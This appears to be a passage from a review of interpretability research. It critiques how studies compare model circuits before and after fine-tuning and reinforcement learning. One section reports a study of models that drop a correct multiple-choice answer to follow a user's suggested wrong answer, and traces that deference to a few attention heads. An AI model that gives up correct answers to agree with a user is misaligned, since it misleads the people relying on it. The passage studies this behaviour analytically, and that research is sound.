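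Wang and colleagues studied a version of the same 1.4-billion-weight model but used a different search method and different tasks. They tested how much their circuits changed when they altered part of the data. They used the result to argue that the circuits were stable, but didn't subtract that change from the change during fine-tuning. Their change rate also adds up the changes at every checkpoint, so an edge that leaves the circuit and returns counts twice.

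Studies also calculate overlap in different ways. Herring and colleagues divide the number of shared neurons by the size of one circuit. The Jaccard index, which is also common, divides the number of shared components by the number that appear in either circuit. Two circuits of equal size that share half their components score 50% by the first measure and 33% by the second.

### Circuit retention under reinforcement learning

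*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* uses circuit overlap to explain why reinforcement learning (RL) often damages older abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. To find each model's circuit, they trained a mask that selects which attention heads have their outputs replaced with those from an altered question, such as one with the answer options swapped. The replacements had to make the model give the altered question's answer while involving as few heads as possible.

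The last column below is the overlap we would expect if each post-trained circuit were a random set of heads of the same size.

| Model | Heads in circuit | Share of all heads | Base circuit retained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 297 | 51.6% | 100% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 265 | 46.0% | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | About 296 | 51.4% | 68% | 51% |

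The gap between RL's 68% retention and supervised fine-tuning's 52% is proportionally larger after subtracting the overlap expected by chance. RL retained 17 percentage points more of the base circuit than chance would predict, and supervised fine-tuning only 6. But an overlap so close to chance could also mean that the search is unreliable, and the paper doesn't report repeated searches on the same model. In the runs the researchers followed over time, retention after the second pass through the data was 72.5% for RL and 59.0% for supervised fine-tuning.

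RL's retention had risen from 69.8% after the first pass. The paper suggests that continued RL may restore disrupted parts of the circuit, but noise in the search could produce the same small rise. It is also unclear where RL started, because the paper describes it as continuing from the supervised model but plots retention for both from 100%. If RL did start from the supervised model, it must have brought heads back into the circuit, which is different from preserving them.

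The circuits are for chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, but the forgetting was on other tests, such as common-sense reasoning and instruction following. The RL model did better on those tests, but the researchers didn't look for the circuits behind them. The result fits the finding that RL tends to change fewer weights, but it doesn't establish that older mechanisms survived. The experiment also covers only one model's attention heads, and circuits containing about half of them are too large to describe a mechanism in any detail.

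In the same paper, the RL model's predictions had moved further from the original model's than the supervised model's had, even though the RL model's circuit overlapped more with the original circuit. Ranking two training methods by how much they change a model's predictions can therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how much they change its circuit.

### When the circuit stays but the computation changes

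A network's mechanism can change even when circuit overlap is high, just as it can when weight overlap is high. In the network ReLU(x) + c·ReLU(x − 1), setting c = −1 limits the output to 1. Changing c to +1 makes the output rise twice as fast above x = 1 as it does between 0 and 1. Both versions use the same two neurons and connections, so their circuits overlap completely.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, faced this problem after training models to have smaller circuits. The procedure removes the least important edges, trains a LoRA adapter to reproduce the original model's predictions through the remaining edges, and repeats. It keeps each cut only if the model still does the task and predicts ordinary text about as well as before. The resulting circuit was on average 8.1 times smaller than the one the strongest published search method found in the original model, and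 it was smaller in 30 of 32 task-model combinations.

The edges of the small circuit were usually already important. When he searched the original model, the circuit he found contained a median of 100% of them, compared with 8% for a random set. Senthil Kumar nevertheless says that overlap can't by itself show that the computation is unchanged, because the weights moved. He therefore added behavioural checks:

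- The small circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of unseen examples.
- It helped predict which examples the original model would get wrong. Given one example that the model got wrong and one that it got right, the circuit ranked them correctly 89% of the time, compared with 65% for an equally small circuit from the original model.

These checks are useful but inconclusive, because the adapter was trained to match the original's predictions. Senthil Kumar points out that this objective constrains the outputs but not the internal steps.

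Senthil Kumar tested the steps directly in GPT-2, using the task of naming the person who receives a gift. Another study had identified 26 attention heads that carry out an algorithm for this task. When he swapped the algorithm's key variable between prompts, the small circuit switched to the other name, as it should, in 93.0% of cases. A matched circuit with the original weights switched in 73.5% of cases, and the whole unmodified model in 64.5%.

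The condensed model follows the published algorithm more closely than the original model does. It also lost three of the eight backup heads, which mainly take over when the primary heads fail. The training seems to have simplified the mechanism, even though it used edges that were already important. This kind of training is unusual, but ordinary fine-tuning can also shrink circuits. After supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, the same search found circuits about half as large as those in the original models.

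### A mechanism for following hints

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) relied more on interventions than on overlap. They studied cases in which a hint makes a model abandon a correct answer. For instance, a model that would have correctly chosen C on a multiple-choice question switches to B when the user adds "I think the answer is B". The other hints were a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong answer.

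The effects of all four kinds of hint depended largely on the same few heads. The researchers reset the outputs of eight heads to what they would have been without the hint. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, this restored the correct answer in 69% to 92% of new cases, compared with at most 8% for random heads. In a 14-billion-weight model, the effect was spread over more heads.

To test whether post-training had built this behaviour into the heads, the team copied the base model's query and output weights for those heads into the post-trained model. The model still followed hints about as often as before, so the change in behaviour must come mostly from elsewhere, such as different inputs from earlier layers. Comparing only the circuit's weights would miss this change.

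The prompt format also affected whether the mechanism seemed to be present. When questions were given as plain text, base models often abandoned correct answers to follow hints. In chat format, most base models rarely answered the same questions correctly, so they had few correct answers to abandon, and post-training appeared to have created the tendency. With plain text, post-training reduced the tendency in four of six model families and increased it in one, but that increase was not significant when the researchers scored the models' written answers.

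Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, it followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads that the team had identified in a different post-trained Llama model reversed 54% to 73% of the switches. This is good evidence that a little training made an existing mechanism available in a new format, although the fine-tuned models were less accurate without hints.

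The final reinforcement learning (RL) stage increased the influence of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons with the DPO-trained versions just before it, and the increase was statistically significant in 11. The influence didn't change in the only 70-billion-weight model, but that model's RL update was 1/45 the size of the update to its 8-billion-weight counterpart.

To locate the change, the researchers ran each version of a model with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers and its own weights for everything else. When the hint was a suggested answer, this swap moved the hint's influence 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level, in both directions and in both models tested.

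The first control experiment in one of the models, Tulu-3-8B, failed a rule the team had set in advance, because exchanging random sets of layers worked about as well if they included layer 17, which contains an important head of the circuit. The team then ran new controls that avoided all the layers thought to matter, and each moved the effect by less than 30%. The new controls support the claim that the middle layers matter, but the earlier failure shows that the change can also act through a later layer.

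The study supports the conclusion that post-training didn't build this circuit from nothing, but it doesn't show that every step stayed the same. The researchers tested the path between the two main groups of heads in only one small model, and in that model the effect of random heads also passed through that path. The circuit played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers.

### Different circuits for one computation

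Low overlap between circuits may not mean that the model uses different mechanisms, even if each circuit is accurate. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to predict D. The researchers built the sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition with a natural mixture. Testing five models in all five conditions, with three repeats, gave 75 circuits.

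The circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band resembled each other slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rare words were bigger. In Pythia-1.4B, only 15.4% of all the edges found appeared in every condition.

If the edges found in only one band served a special purpose, they should help mainly with words from that band. The researchers added them to the edges shared by all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.76 on the edges' own band and by 0.73 on the others. Across the models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The band-specific edges had no benefit by themselves.

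Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in all but the smallest model. All five conditions shared between 85% and 100% of the induction circuit, the standard mechanism for copying. The paper concludes that the search keeps a different selection of largely interchangeable edges each time, and calls the apparent difference "phantom specialization".

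The way researchers test a circuit can hide this variety. Some tests keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections active, including those the search rejected. This can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 0.85 compared with keeping only the selected connections. Studies that select whole heads, including the entity-tracking study and the comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning, can't show which of a head's connections matter.

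*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for alternative circuits by penalising overlap with other circuits for the same task. On a range of standard tasks, it found several circuits that had little in common but were all small, accurate and complete. One circuit had only three edges, and none was indispensable.

The two papers interpret such variety differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes many circuits that carry out the same computation, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* refers to competing mechanisms. Both are possible. A network could limit a number to 1 using two different mechanisms in parallel, one subtracting the excess and the other working from the shortfall, then add the results. If the final answer depends only on which option gets the highest total, either mechanism might be enough, and a search could return either one. A search could also return different connections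 that carry out the same steps, as seems to happen in the copying task.

Overlap doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers need to exchange parts between the circuits or test their intermediate values. A redundant mechanism can also survive in part. If a base model uses two routes and its post-trained version relies mainly on one, comparing a single circuit from each model would give a misleading yes or no.

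### Comparing sets of implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a criterion that allows one mechanism to have many circuits. An explanation's implementations are the networks it correctly describes, and two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The aim is to find out whether two networks share an explanation without having to write it down.

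Nobody can list all the implementations, so the method generates samples. It changes or removes components that don't belong to a network's circuit, which should leave the explanation intact. It then repeats these steps:

1. Create two variants of the first network and two of the second.
2. Check whether a variant of the first network has internal states at least as similar to those of its sibling as to those of a variant of the second. If so, add one point.
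3. Do the same starting from the second network.

If s is the total number of points after n rounds, the score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If the variants always resemble their own siblings more than the other network's variants, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If they resemble their siblings more only about half the time, s/n is about 1 and the score is close to 1. For example, if siblings are more similar in 90 of 100 rounds for the first network and 80 for the second, s/n is 1.7 and the score is 0.3.

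The formula can give a perfect score of 1 even when the two sets of variants are clearly different. This would happen if the first network's variants were all nearly identical and the second's were spread widely around them, because the first network would earn a point in every round and the second would earn none.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network classifies lists of ten numbers by whether they contain each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms by hand and turned each into 100 transformers with different weights and architectures. Four algorithms sort the numbers and check the result, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

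Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is strong evidence that the score can depend on the algorithm when accuracy is the same and the weights differ, at least in small networks built for the purpose.

Sun and Toneva then applied the method to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes use one kind of circuit and GPT-2 models use another. The scores matched this split, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The researchers couldn't explain why some pairs from different families scored higher than expected.

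The language-model result is less convincing than the test on hand-built networks. GPT-2 and Pythia have different architectures and training data, so their internal states might fall into two groups even if they solved the task the same way. The method also requires knowing which components are outside the circuit. If a network has several valid circuits, the choice of circuit affects which variants the method generates.

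When the score is used to compare a base model with its post-trained version, it can also be close to 1 even if post-training changed an important step. This happens if removing components changes the internal states much more than post-training did, because variants of the two models are then about as similar to each other as variants of the same model are. Before relying on the score, a researcher would have to show that it falls when someone deliberately changes the mechanism in a similar pair of models.

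The score also depends on how we compare internal states. Sun and Toneva measure how well a linear map can turn each network's states into the other's. Rotations don't affect this measure, nor should they, but two networks that carry out the same steps could look different if one encodes the intermediate values non-linearly.

Finally, whether two mechanisms are equivalent depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva explain that defining an algorithm without choosing a level leads to absurd results, so they define equivalence only between explanations at a chosen level. Two of their sorting algorithms are the same when described as "sort the numbers, then check them" but different when the description includes how they sort. A claim that a mechanism survived post-training therefore has to specify which steps must stay the same and which details may change.
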